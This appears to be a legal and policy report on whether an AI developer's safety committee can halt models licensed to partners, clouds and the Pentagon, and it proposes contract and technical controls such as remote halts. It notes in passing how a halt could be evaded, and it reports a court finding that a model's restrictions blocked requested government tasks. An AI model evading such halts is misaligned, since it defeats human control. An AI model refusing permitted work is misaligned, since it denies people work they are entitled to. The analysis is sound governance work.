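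InfoQ (2026) reported in July that a large Dutch bank wouldn't allow Claude on Foundry, partly because flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, flagged content from models hosted on Azure stays on Azure's infrastructure, where Anthropic can review it, and only data without prompts or answers, such as classifier scores and billing records, goes to Anthropic's own systems.

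In September, Anthropic began to relax the retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from business customers. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would eventually let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control while Anthropic's safety checks continued.

On Bedrock, AWS now retains prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and 5.1 and may have its own staff review what its classifiers flag. It doesn't share them with Anthropic. This answers the main privacy complaint, but Anthropic then depends on AWS to learn about misuse, and a committee can't order a halt over a pattern of attacks unless someone tells it about them.

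AWS could solve much of this by sending Anthropic a summary of each serious incident, with the customer's name and data removed. It might already do so under a private agreement. Each summary would need enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce the problem, and would have to arrive soon enough for Anthropic to act on it. In the June case, Anthropic needed to see the actual technique before it could judge the risk and train a classifier to block it.

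The compromise is also unfinished. Eligible customers on Bedrock are fully exempt from retention only through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS plans to keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days as well, and let them hold the encryption keys and store the data themselves.

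## Does a veto bind a licensee that never agreed to it?

A licensee signs its contract with the developer's management and may never deal with the safety committee, but the committee's veto arguably still binds it. A company can grant only the rights it has authority to grant, and the veto limits the developer's authority over its models. On this argument, the licensee takes its rights subject to the veto, just as someone who sublets a flat from a tenant with two years left on the lease can't stay for ten.

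The argument probably fails because it uses "authority" in two senses. In the first premise, the word means owning the right that the company grants, and in the second it means the power to decide, inside the company, whether to grant that right.

The first premise, that nobody can give what they don't have, is an old rule of property law. But a veto doesn't reduce what the developer owns. OpenAI still has whatever rights exist in its models, and the SSC has a say in how OpenAI uses them. The comparison with the flat would work if OpenAI's nonprofit owned the models and licensed them to the PBC only for releases that the SSC had approved, because the PBC would then have fewer rights to pass on to Microsoft. OpenAI could have done this, but its memorandum with California describes only a contract that lets the SSC approve the PBC's actions.

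### Privity and its main exception

Under the rule of privity, a contract creates duties only for the parties to it. The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. If the PBC licenses a model without the required approval, the nonprofit can sue the PBC for breach of contract, but not the licensee, which isn't a party to that contract.

The main exception is a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. A company that knows about someone else's contract and deliberately gets one side to break it, without a good justification, may have to compensate the other side. If a partner's executives knew that the PBC needed the SSC's approval and pressed the PBC's management to send the weights without it, the nonprofit might have a claim against the partner. The claim would be much weaker if the partner had obtained the weights properly and only used them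 after a halt, because that use wouldn't cause the PBC to break its contract with the nonprofit.

### What the partner knew when it signed

The second premise is partly right, because a veto can limit what a developer's executives may do. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the company has told them, that it wants them to act. A chief executive who knows that a license needs the committee's approval lacks actual authority to sign it if the committee hasn't approved it.

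The license may bind the company anyway through apparent authority, which is covered in section 2.03 of the same Restatement, a summary of American case law. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that a company is responsible for an agent's act if the other side reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the company did. Appointing someone chief executive is usually enough for ordinary business contracts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the agent's own acts, and that the other side's reliance must be reasonably justified.

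A partner that has never heard of the veto is well protected. OpenAI's larger partners would find it hard to claim they didn't know about it, since two attorneys general have announced the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases, and Microsoft had to consent to the restructuring that produced those commitments.

A partner can know that the SSC exists without knowing that a particular contract needs its approval. The terms of its approval right are secret, so a partner could reasonably assume that the right covers product launches and not licenses. Large companies also commonly ask the other side to state in the contract that it has obtained every internal approval it needs. A partner with that statement has a good case that it believed the developer's executives, unless it knew the statement was false.

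Apparent authority determines only whether the developer made a valid license, so the partner's knowledge matters mainly on the day it signs. If the license is valid, the partner has all the rights it grants, and learning about a halt months later doesn't reduce them.

### Acts beyond a company's power

Companies once escaped contracts by arguing that their charters did not allow them to sign. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law mostly ended this. The section, *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* (Delaware Code, 2012), provides that no act or transfer by a corporation is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it.

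The section leaves a few ways to challenge an unauthorized act. The corporation can sue the directors or officers responsible, the attorney general can ask a court to stop the corporation from conducting unauthorized business, and a stockholder can ask a court to block the act. A stockholder suit could matter at OpenAI, because the nonprofit owns stock in the PBC. If the act is part of a contract, the court can stop performance only if every party to the contract is also a party to the lawsuit and the result would be fair. The court can award the partner compensation for its losses, but not for the profits it expected.

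A stockholder who wants to stop a deal has to act early. In *SEPTA v. Volgenau* (2012), a stockholder argued that a merger violated the company's charter, but had not asked the court to block it. According to Widener Law, the court held that section 124 prevented the stockholder from undoing the merger. Widener's commentator was surprised that the section applied at all. The directors could still face a claim for breach of duty. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute* also distinguishes between undoing a closed deal and suing the people who approved it. By analogy, the nonprofit would have a much better chance of blocking a delivery of weights than of reversing one.

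It is uncertain whether Delaware's section 124 covers a safety veto. An AI developer plainly has the power to license its models, and the veto restricts only how it decides to do so. The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Ultra Vires Acts* protects transactions that go beyond a company's stated purpose or exceed a limit its charter puts on an officer's authority, but section 124 mentions only the corporation's own capacity or power. If a veto falls outside section 124, ordinary agency rules apply, and whether the partner knew of the veto matters more.

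A developer could also write a stronger veto. The operating agreement of CompoSecure, a maker of metal payment cards, required the company's board and investors to approve certain contracts. Any such contract without those approvals was "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". In *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court held that such a contract would be void from the start, even if the company had behaved as though it were valid. A lower court then found that the clause didn't cover the contract in dispute, so CompoSecure was still bound by that contract.

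CompoSecure was a limited liability company, not a corporation, and Delaware has since made it easier for such companies to ratify void acts. Still, the case suggests that an internal approval rule can void a company's contract with an outsider if the rule explicitly states that consequence. Nobody has published a provision like that from OpenAI's documents.

### One model, three dates

Suppose a developer licenses its models to a partner in June, with its safety committee's approval. The license lets the partner use the models in its products and has no term about safety halts. The developer delivers the weights of a new model on February 1. On March 1 the committee sees evidence that the model could help someone make a pathogen, and halts it. The partner wants to launch on April 1.

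On these facts, the partner can probably launch without breaking the license. It has a valid right to use the model and already has the weights. The developer can show the partner its evidence and ask it to wait. It can also refuse to help with the launch, unless the license requires that help. But if the developer declares the license suspended without a right to suspend it, the developer is in breach.

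If the license predates the committee, the partner's position is even stronger. The companies had no committee approval to obtain when they signed, and a developer can't take back rights it has sold by creating a new committee. Amendments could change this, because each one is a new decision by the developer. OpenAI set up the SSC after it first licensed a model to Microsoft but before the 2025 and 2026 amendments, so the SSC might have been able to insist that those amendments include a term on halts.

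Suppose the chief executive signed the license without the committee's required approval. If the partner had no reason to know this, apparent authority probably makes the license valid, and the April launch can go ahead. If the partner knew, the developer can argue that there is no license, so the partner has no right to use the weights. A judge might then block the launch. But the developer would need to object quickly. If its board found out in February and kept accepting the partner's payments, a court could decide that the developer had ratified the license.

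If the developer hasn't delivered the weights by March 1, it can keep them, and the halt takes effect without the partner's agreement. This is the safest case for the committee, unless the developer has promised to deliver the weights.

### When obeying the committee breaks the contract

Suppose instead that the license entitles the partner to every new model, and that the developer must deliver this one by March 15. The committee's March 1 halt still binds the developer, but obeying it would break the developer's contract with the partner.

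The halt probably doesn't excuse the breach. Contract law sometimes excuses a company when an outside event, such as a government order, prevents it from meeting its obligations. The export control order that made Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026 was such an event. A decision by the developer's own committee doesn't count as an outside event unless the contract treats it as one.

The usual remedy is damages, which aim to leave the partner as well off financially as if the developer had delivered. If the partner would have made $80 million from the new model but makes $60 million using a competitor's, it has lost $20 million. The partner has to prove the loss with reasonable certainty, which is hard for a product that never launched. Many technology contracts also cap damages or exclude lost profits. The veto still keeps the model off the market, but the developer has to pay damages,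 which gives its management a reason to press the committee to lift the veto.

The nonprofit could try to reduce the cost by asking a court to block the delivery under section 124, because the court then couldn't award the $20 million in expected profits. But it would first have to persuade the court that the veto limits the corporation's power and not just its executives' authority.

The partner may prefer specific performance, a court order to deliver the model. Courts generally grant this only when money isn't an adequate substitute and the order would be fair. The partner could argue that no other company can supply this model. The developer would reply that the partner was asking the judge to override a safety committee on a question about pathogens. Most judges would probably refuse the order, but the partner would have a better chance if the committee's evidence was weak or equally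 capable models were already on sale.

The developer can avoid the breach if the contract makes the committee's approval a condition precedent, an event that has to happen before a duty arises. If the developer promises to deliver each model "within 30 days of the safety committee's approval" instead of "within 30 days of completing it," it has no duty to deliver a model the committee has halted.

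The developer can't use such a condition in bad faith. Under the prevention doctrine, a party that wrongfully stops a condition from being met can't use the unmet condition as an excuse not to perform. If management persuaded the committee to withhold approval so that the developer could keep a profitable model to itself, the partner could still sue. A condition on delivery also doesn't cover weights the partner already has, so the developer needs a restriction on their use.

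### Copyright in weights

A partner that agrees in writing not to launch a halted model may still break its promise. How easily the developer can stop the partner depends partly on what the developer owns. Copyright would be the most useful basis for a claim, because the developer could then rely on the rule about license conditions in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and no one individually chooses the billions of numbers in a model. People select the training data and the method, and an automated process produces the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to prompting an image generator, which the US Copyright Office usually doesn't consider enough to make someone the image's author. They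 add that weights are purely functional, and that copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation.

A reasonable objection is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though a machine produces it and people can't read it. Someone who copies a model's weights also copies a whole file, not just an idea or an interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original. This seems right for most of the numbers in a model, though a developer could argue that its many choices during training add up to authorship.

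A developer might instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. But it rarely owns that data, and automated collection from the internet involves little of the creative selection that copyright requires. Claiming that the weights contain the training data would also help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for copying their work.

The code that runs the model has a stronger claim to copyright. But Henderson and Lemley point out that this code is usually simple and easy to replace, so a partner with the weights could write its own.

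European law may give developers more protection. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) finds copyright in weights hard to establish but suggests that the EU's separate database right could cover them. That right is based on investment in a database and doesn't require a creative author. It wouldn't help a developer stop a launch in the United States, which has no equivalent.

### Trade secrets, contracts and injunctions

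Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, even if the information has no human author. The unpublished weights of a leading model should qualify. A partner that received them under a duty to limit their use can be liable for exceeding that limit. A license would create such a limit if it forbade the partner to launch a model before the committee approved it, but not if it simply allowed commercial use, because the partner would then have permission to launch.

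This protection ends if the weights become public. Henderson and Lemley note that people often re-upload open models with the license terms changed or missing, and that terms bind only those who deal with the company. If a partner published a halted model, the developer could sue the partner but would have little hold over strangers who downloaded the model innocently. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, so it offers limited protection against competitors who learn about a model by studying its answers.

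A contract claim is the most direct, since the partner promised to wait and didn't. But federal copyright law can override state contract law when a contract would create rights equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties doesn't create such rights, and many courts have followed it. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, have become more willing to reject such contract claims.

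Their doubts apply mainly to standard terms that a company posts online for everyone. As of December 2024, they knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. Meta sent takedown requests when copies of its Llama model spread online, but gave up as the copies multiplied. A developer with one large partner has an easier task because it knows who has the weights, and both companies' lawyers have negotiated the contract. A promise to delay a launch for safety reasons also resembles copyright less than a ban on copying does. Such a promise seems likely to be enforceable, though there is little direct precedent for AI models.

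To stop the April 1 launch, the developer would need a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. It would have to show that it was likely to win and that the launch would cause harm that money couldn't repair. The judge would also consider the public interest and the harm to the partner. Courts can hear urgent requests within days, so a month should be enough if the developer starts promptly.

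The developer's evidence about pathogens would help it argue both irreparable harm and the public interest, but it might have to show the judge dangerous test results, probably under seal. Its request for an injunction would look much weaker if the developer was still selling the same model itself. The request would fail without a written restriction or some other legal right to enforce, however dangerous the model was.

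### When a partner sells the license or goes bankrupt

The company that agreed to a restriction may not be the one that later holds the model. In the United States, the holder of a non-exclusive copyright or patent license generally can't transfer it to another company without the licensor's consent. Ordinary contract rights are usually transferable unless the contract forbids transfer. If model weights have neither copyright nor patent protection, a partner could argue that the more permissive rule applies. Doubts about whether copyright covers weights therefore weaken a developer's control over who gets the model as well as what they do with it.

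A takeover may not count as an assignment. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a common type of merger, in which the acquired company survives as a subsidiary, didn't transfer that company's contracts. A competitor could therefore gain access to the weights by buying a partner, without the developer's consent.

A partner can't sublicense more rights than it has, so if its own license excludes halted models, a sublicensee shouldn't get a right to release them either. The developer may still have trouble enforcing this if its claim rests on trade secrets, because a sublicensee that neither knew nor had reason to know about the restriction has a good defense.

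Bankruptcy changes some of these rules. A bankrupt company can usually keep or sell its useful contracts, even if they forbid transfer. However, Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that non-exclusive intellectual property licenses may be an exception, and that appeals courts disagree on its scope. In the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, a bankrupt company can't keep such a license for its own use without the licensor's consent. In the First and Fifth Circuits, it needs consent only if it plans to transfer the license. *Monopoly Meets Marketplace* (Singer, 2026) also describes the law as unsettled.

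A developer could use this power to get something it failed to negotiate earlier, by consenting only if the partner agreed to obey safety halts. But objections don't always succeed. In *In re Village Roadshow Entertainment Group USA Inc*, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let a bankrupt film company sell certain derivative rights to Alcon Media Group over the objections of Warner Brothers and Regency, which had agreements covering those rights.

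### When the developer goes bankrupt

A partner's rights can outlast the developer. A bankrupt company may reject a contract under which both sides still have duties, and the rejection counts as a breach. In 1985 an appeals court held in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* that a licensee lost its rights to a technology when the bankrupt owner rejected the license. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets licensees of intellectual property choose to keep their rights after a rejection.

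*Public Law 100-506* (US Congress, 1988) lets a licensee treat a rejected license as terminated or keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the bankruptcy. If it keeps those rights, it must continue paying royalties, and the bankruptcy trustee can't interfere with them. The law's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so secret weights should qualify even if they have no copyright.

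A partner with a copy of a model could therefore keep using it until the license ended. It generally couldn't make the bankrupt developer perform its other duties, which might include monitoring for misuse or fixing safety problems. It would have no right under section 365(n) to anything the developer created after filing for bankruptcy, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. A promise to supply every new model would lose most of its value, and the old model would stay in use with less supervision.

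Any limits in the license should survive too, since the partner keeps only the rights it had before. But if the partner needs a committee's approval to launch a model, and that committee has dissolved, a court would have to decide whether the partner can never launch the model or no longer needs approval.

The bankrupt developer may also sell its models. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets it sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests if certain conditions are met. DailyDAC warns that a licensee that doesn't object to the sale might lose its rights. But in the *Crumbs Bake Shop Trademark License Opinion* (2014), which concerned a bankrupt cupcake chain, the judge held that a sale didn't extinguish licensees' rights under section 365(n) without their consent.

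A safety committee's veto that rests on the developer's charter, or on its contract with a parent company, doesn't automatically bind a buyer of the developer's model weights. The buyer would have to agree to a similar restriction, or the court would have to impose one as part of the sale.

Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI characters, is an early example. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell or license its assets free and clear of claims and interests, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two companies won the auction in December. Smirks and Pangs is to buy the consumer service, including the brand, apps and AI models, for more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a non-exclusive, perpetual license to some of the company's intellectual property, according to *Character.ai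 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Rijo (2026) reports in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* that Disney's license covers nine patents and the code for training, safety and serving systems, but not the finished models, so the case doesn't test what happens to a licensee that holds a bankrupt developer's weights. Since 66 of Character.ai's 86 employees had left for Disney, the models' new owner won't have most of the people who built them. It will need its own staff to judge whether the models are safe.

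The sale also shows how a seller can omit conditions meant to bind a buyer. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any company that acquired the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract Character.AI then offered to bidders contained none of them and sold everything "as is". The conditions concerned data, not the release of models, and Character.AI isn't known to have had a safety veto, but a veto could be left out of a sale contract in the same way.

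The final terms set one limit on what the buyer gets by excluding the accounts and data of users under 18. The court can still add other limits because it has not yet approved either sale. It has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

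## What partners must agree to, and why they may refuse

A partner that runs a model on its own systems generally has to obey a safety committee's order to halt only if it has agreed to. Eight contract terms would give the committee roughly the same power over a partner as it has over the developer. Some of these terms appear in published policies and agreements, but no AI company seems to have published a contract with all eight.

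A phone maker might license a developer's models for the assistant on its phones. It would hold the weights, run the models in its own data centers, and let mobile networks offer the assistant under their own brands.

### Terms for before the launch

The strongest term is that the developer won't deliver a model until the developer's safety committee has cleared it. This works even if the phone maker is careless or dishonest, because it can't launch a model it doesn't have. Without this term, the phone maker may already have the weights when the committee first sees the test results, and everything after that depends on the phone maker's cooperation. The clearance should apply to one exact version, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release.

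The phone maker will mostly complain about lost time. Its engineers may need weeks to make a large model run well on its machines, and they'd like to start while the safety tests are still running. They can do much of this work with a dummy model, which has the same structure as the real one but random numbers in place of the trained weights.

The companies also need a shared definition of deployment, because it determines when the other duties begin. The definition should cover previews, trials with a small share of users, and everyday use by the phone maker's own staff. Otherwise the phone maker could give a model to 50,000 customers and call it an experiment, much as Microsoft's engineers may have done in India. But if every bug fix counted as a deployment, the committee would get hundreds of requests and probably stop reading them. A workable definition might cover new weights, a new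 group of users, or a new ability, such as making payments.

Before each deployment, the phone maker would have to give notice, perhaps 14 days, and describe the users, the safeguards and the tools the model can operate. A committee that cleared a model for answering questions may not have considered what it could do with access to someone's messages and banking app. Without notice, the committee would learn of that access only when the public did. The contract must also specify what happens if the committee doesn't reply. Treating silence as consent seems reasonable for small changes but not for a new model.

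Equal safeguards keep attackers from getting through more easily on the partner's product. Suppose the developer's own app blocks 99% of requests for help breaking into a stranger's phone, and the phone maker's assistant blocks 80%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once on the app and an 89% chance on the assistant. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once tends to work again, but attackers would still go to the assistant. The contract could require the phone maker to match the developer's results on a shared set of attacks, without requiring the same software.

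### Terms for after the launch

Once the model is in use, the committee needs the phone maker to suspend or withdraw it on demand. Unless the contract requires this, the developer can only ask. The contract should set a deadline in hours, name a contact who can be reached at night, and require the phone maker to comply before disputing the demand. Suspension would leave the weights in place while the developer looked for a fix, and withdrawal would require the phone maker to delete them.

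Access to logs and a right to audit let the committee check whether the halt worked. The phone maker might believe it had turned the model off but have missed one data center. The committee can also use logs to find misuse that would justify a halt. An outside auditor could inspect the logs without showing customers' conversations to the developer.

The mobile networks need the same duties, through a flow-down clause. Otherwise a network with its own copy of the model could keep running it after the phone maker had obeyed the halt. Delays also add up when an order is passed along a chain. If each company has 24 hours to comply and tell the next one, a company three steps from the developer can keep the model running for three days without breaking its contract. The developer can avoid these added delays by keeping a list of everyone with a copy and notifying them all at once.

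These duties are worth little without a remedy that works within hours or days. A court may take weeks to order the phone maker to stop, and damages come long after the harm. The contract could instead set a payment for each day of delay, but American courts won't enforce it if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the developer's loss. That loss may be small even when the danger is large, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the contract.

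A technical remedy would be faster. The developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on secure chips that need a new key from the developer every day. If the committee ordered a halt, the developer would stop issuing keys. A determined company with the machines in its own building might defeat the chips' protections, but it would be unlikely to do so by accident. The phone maker would reasonably worry that a fault in the developer's key system could take its assistant offline.

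Most of these terms matter much less if the developer runs the model itself. The developer then mainly needs the right to stop service without owing damages, and some control over the tools that partners connect to the model.

### Anthropic's clause on third-party environments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to train and release, contains the closest published text to a term on equal safeguards. Version 2.1, effective March 2025, set a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models including those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

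Before deploying such a model, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that it would find and fix any breach promptly. It also had to document how models would meet these criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". A matching clause covered protecting weights from theft. Anthropic first used the standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

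The clause bound Anthropic, not Amazon or Google. It still put some indirect pressure on them, because Anthropic could hardly document safeguards on a cloud company's systems without that company's help. But the clause required only a document, and Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether it was good enough.

Another part of the policy depended on partners without mentioning them. Anthropic promised to "de-deploy" a model and replace it with a less capable one if it couldn't adequately reduce the model's risks. On Amazon's Bedrock, AWS runs the model, so Anthropic can't do that alone. It could be sure of keeping the promise only if AWS had agreed to act on request.

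The policy also required the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. This rule is useful for any developer to copy because it brings safety into the negotiation before anyone has signed. But the officer is an Anthropic employee and has less independence than a committee like OpenAI's SSC is supposed to have.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. The company's terms for Covered Models such as Fable 5.1 now serve some of the same purposes, and contracts extend those terms to partners.

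### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys models for its own use and doesn't resell them. Its contracts still show how much control a powerful organization will leave with a developer.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, describes a deal for the Department to use OpenAI's models in classified settings. OpenAI wrote, "We retain full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. It would supply models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. It could also update its classifiers and check for itself whether the Department was crossing three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

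Going by OpenAI's account, the Department accepted something close to equal safeguards and a right to audit. Keeping the models off devices would also make them easier to halt, since nobody would have to recover copies from the field. But OpenAI doesn't say who operates the cloud, and a cloud company can run a model without the developer, as Microsoft does on Azure.

The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than OpenAI's description of it. It permits the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits repeat existing law or policy. For instance, the ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Department policy already requires human control. OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards isn't in the published passages, though it may be elsewhere in the contract. On March 2 OpenAI announced an addition that rules out deliberate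 surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

The post is less useful on halts. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms. But a safety committee may need to stop a model because new tests show it is dangerous, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. OpenAI mentions no right to suspend service in that case. Its full discretion over the safeguards might amount to such a right, since it could set a classifier to block every request, but the Department would probably object that nobody had agreed to that.

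### Anthropic, Palantir and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic reached the military partly through an intermediary. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude within Palantir's systems. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Semafor reported that an Anthropic employee had asked someone at Palantir about the operation, and that the question alarmed Palantir, which told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters.

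If Semafor's account is right, it shows why a contract needs a term on logs. A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask the company in between, which has its own relationship with the customer to protect.

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement.

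On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc, the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The companies had also disagreed with the government over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. Anthropic had won a parallel case in August and said it was considering all options.

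The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a developer that insists on safety terms the Pentagon won't accept, though developers can still ask for them. The disputed terms concerned how the model could be used, not whether the developer could halt it. But a right to withdraw a model would probably worry a military more than a ban on certain uses, because the developer could exercise it in the middle of an operation. Government lawyers had argued in the litigation that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

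Wired reported in March that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, had told a court that the company had no remote off switch for the government's Claude systems. Even an update needed approval from the government and its cloud provider. So if an Anthropic committee had ordered a halt, Claude would have kept running on those systems until the government agreed to stop it.

Google appears to have accepted looser terms. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly discouraged domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. It also reportedly required Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which would be nearly the opposite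 of the control OpenAI describes. Google hasn't published the contract.

### Partners' objections

**Continuity for customers.** Providers often promise business customers that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure a month. A one-day halt would far exceed that allowance, and the partner, not the developer, would have to deal with the customers.

The partner can fix part of this by excluding safety suspensions from its promise and keeping an older model ready to take over. The older model can only serve as a substitute if it doesn't have the same fault. For a hospital or a power company, even a safe substitute might fail in unexpected ways, so the contract could allow a few hours for an orderly switch unless the danger is immediate.

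Many partners compete with the developer and may refuse to give a rival the power to halt their products. If a phone maker's assistant started taking users from the developer's app, and the developer's safety committee then ordered a halt based on secret evidence, the phone maker could not tell whether the danger was real or the developer was protecting its own app.

It would help if the developer could halt the partner's use of a model only when it also halted its own. A reviewer both companies trust could examine the evidence in confidence, and the halt could lapse after 30 days unless the committee renewed it with reasons. This symmetry rule isn't perfect, because a developer with a newer model almost ready would lose much less from stopping the old one. The developer also sometimes has good reason to stop only the partner, for instance if the partner's safeguards have failed and its own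 haven't, and in those cases the reviewer matters more than the symmetry rule.

**Competition law.** If two rivals agree to delay their products, a regulator may suspect them of dividing the market between them. Giving notice before launch may also raise concerns, because it reveals future plans to a competitor. Calling the agreement a safety measure isn't a complete defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

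This objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to a developer and its licensee. Following *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), American courts usually judge limits that a supplier puts on its own product case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A halt that covers one model for a recorded safety reason should be fairly easy to defend, but a promise by Microsoft not to launch its own unrelated models until OpenAI was ready would not be. The companies can also send launch notices only to a small safety team with no role in sales or product planning.

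Governments won't let a developer switch off a weapon or an intelligence system on its own authority, and they have good reasons. A developer's committee isn't accountable to voters, as an elected government is, and it can't see classified information about what would happen if a military system stopped working.

The reasons a military may refuse a safety veto aren't good reasons to keep the government from hearing about a fault. A developer could promise to report a danger immediately and supply a fix or an older model, and a named official could then decide in writing whether to continue. The developer's safety committee could still refuse to deliver new models it hadn't cleared, but it could only warn about models the government already has. That may be the most a military will accept.

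### Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI

A partner can also refuse because the developer depends on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it gained approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among court filings. These decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. Each one needed the support of investors who had contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so no major decision could pass without its approval.

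One of those rights conflicted with a safety promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, had made this clause his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a project, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation.

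Investors commonly ask for a veto over mergers, and there's no sign that Microsoft sought this one to defeat the charter. OpenAI could perhaps have assisted another project without merging with it. Still, the episode is a warning that a safety commitment can fail without anyone repealing it. OpenAI signed an ordinary investor protection that overlapped with the charter's clause, and the person who cared most about the clause found out late.

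Microsoft had leverage beyond its formal rights. OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, without consulting Microsoft. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and other members of his team. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking in OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion.

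Microsoft never had to carry out the plan. Altman returned within days, after exchanging messages with Nadella and Microsoft's Kevin Scott about who should join OpenAI's new board. Nadella rejected one suggestion, and Scott answered another with "Strong strong no". GeekWire describes this as close to a shadow veto.

The dispute was about Altman's candor, not about halting a model, and Nadella testified that hiring the staff was not his preferred outcome. He feared they would otherwise go to competitors. But a committee that orders an unpopular halt could face a similar response, because a board can't stop employees from leaving for a partner that could continue the work. Microsoft had the money, the computers and a broad license to OpenAI's technology, so with the staff it could have continued much of OpenAI's work.

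Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the approval rights also covered OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, so Microsoft could bargain over its license before consenting. The terms published in October 2025 don't specify whether Microsoft kept similar rights. OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which would make any lasting dispute expensive.

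### Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic

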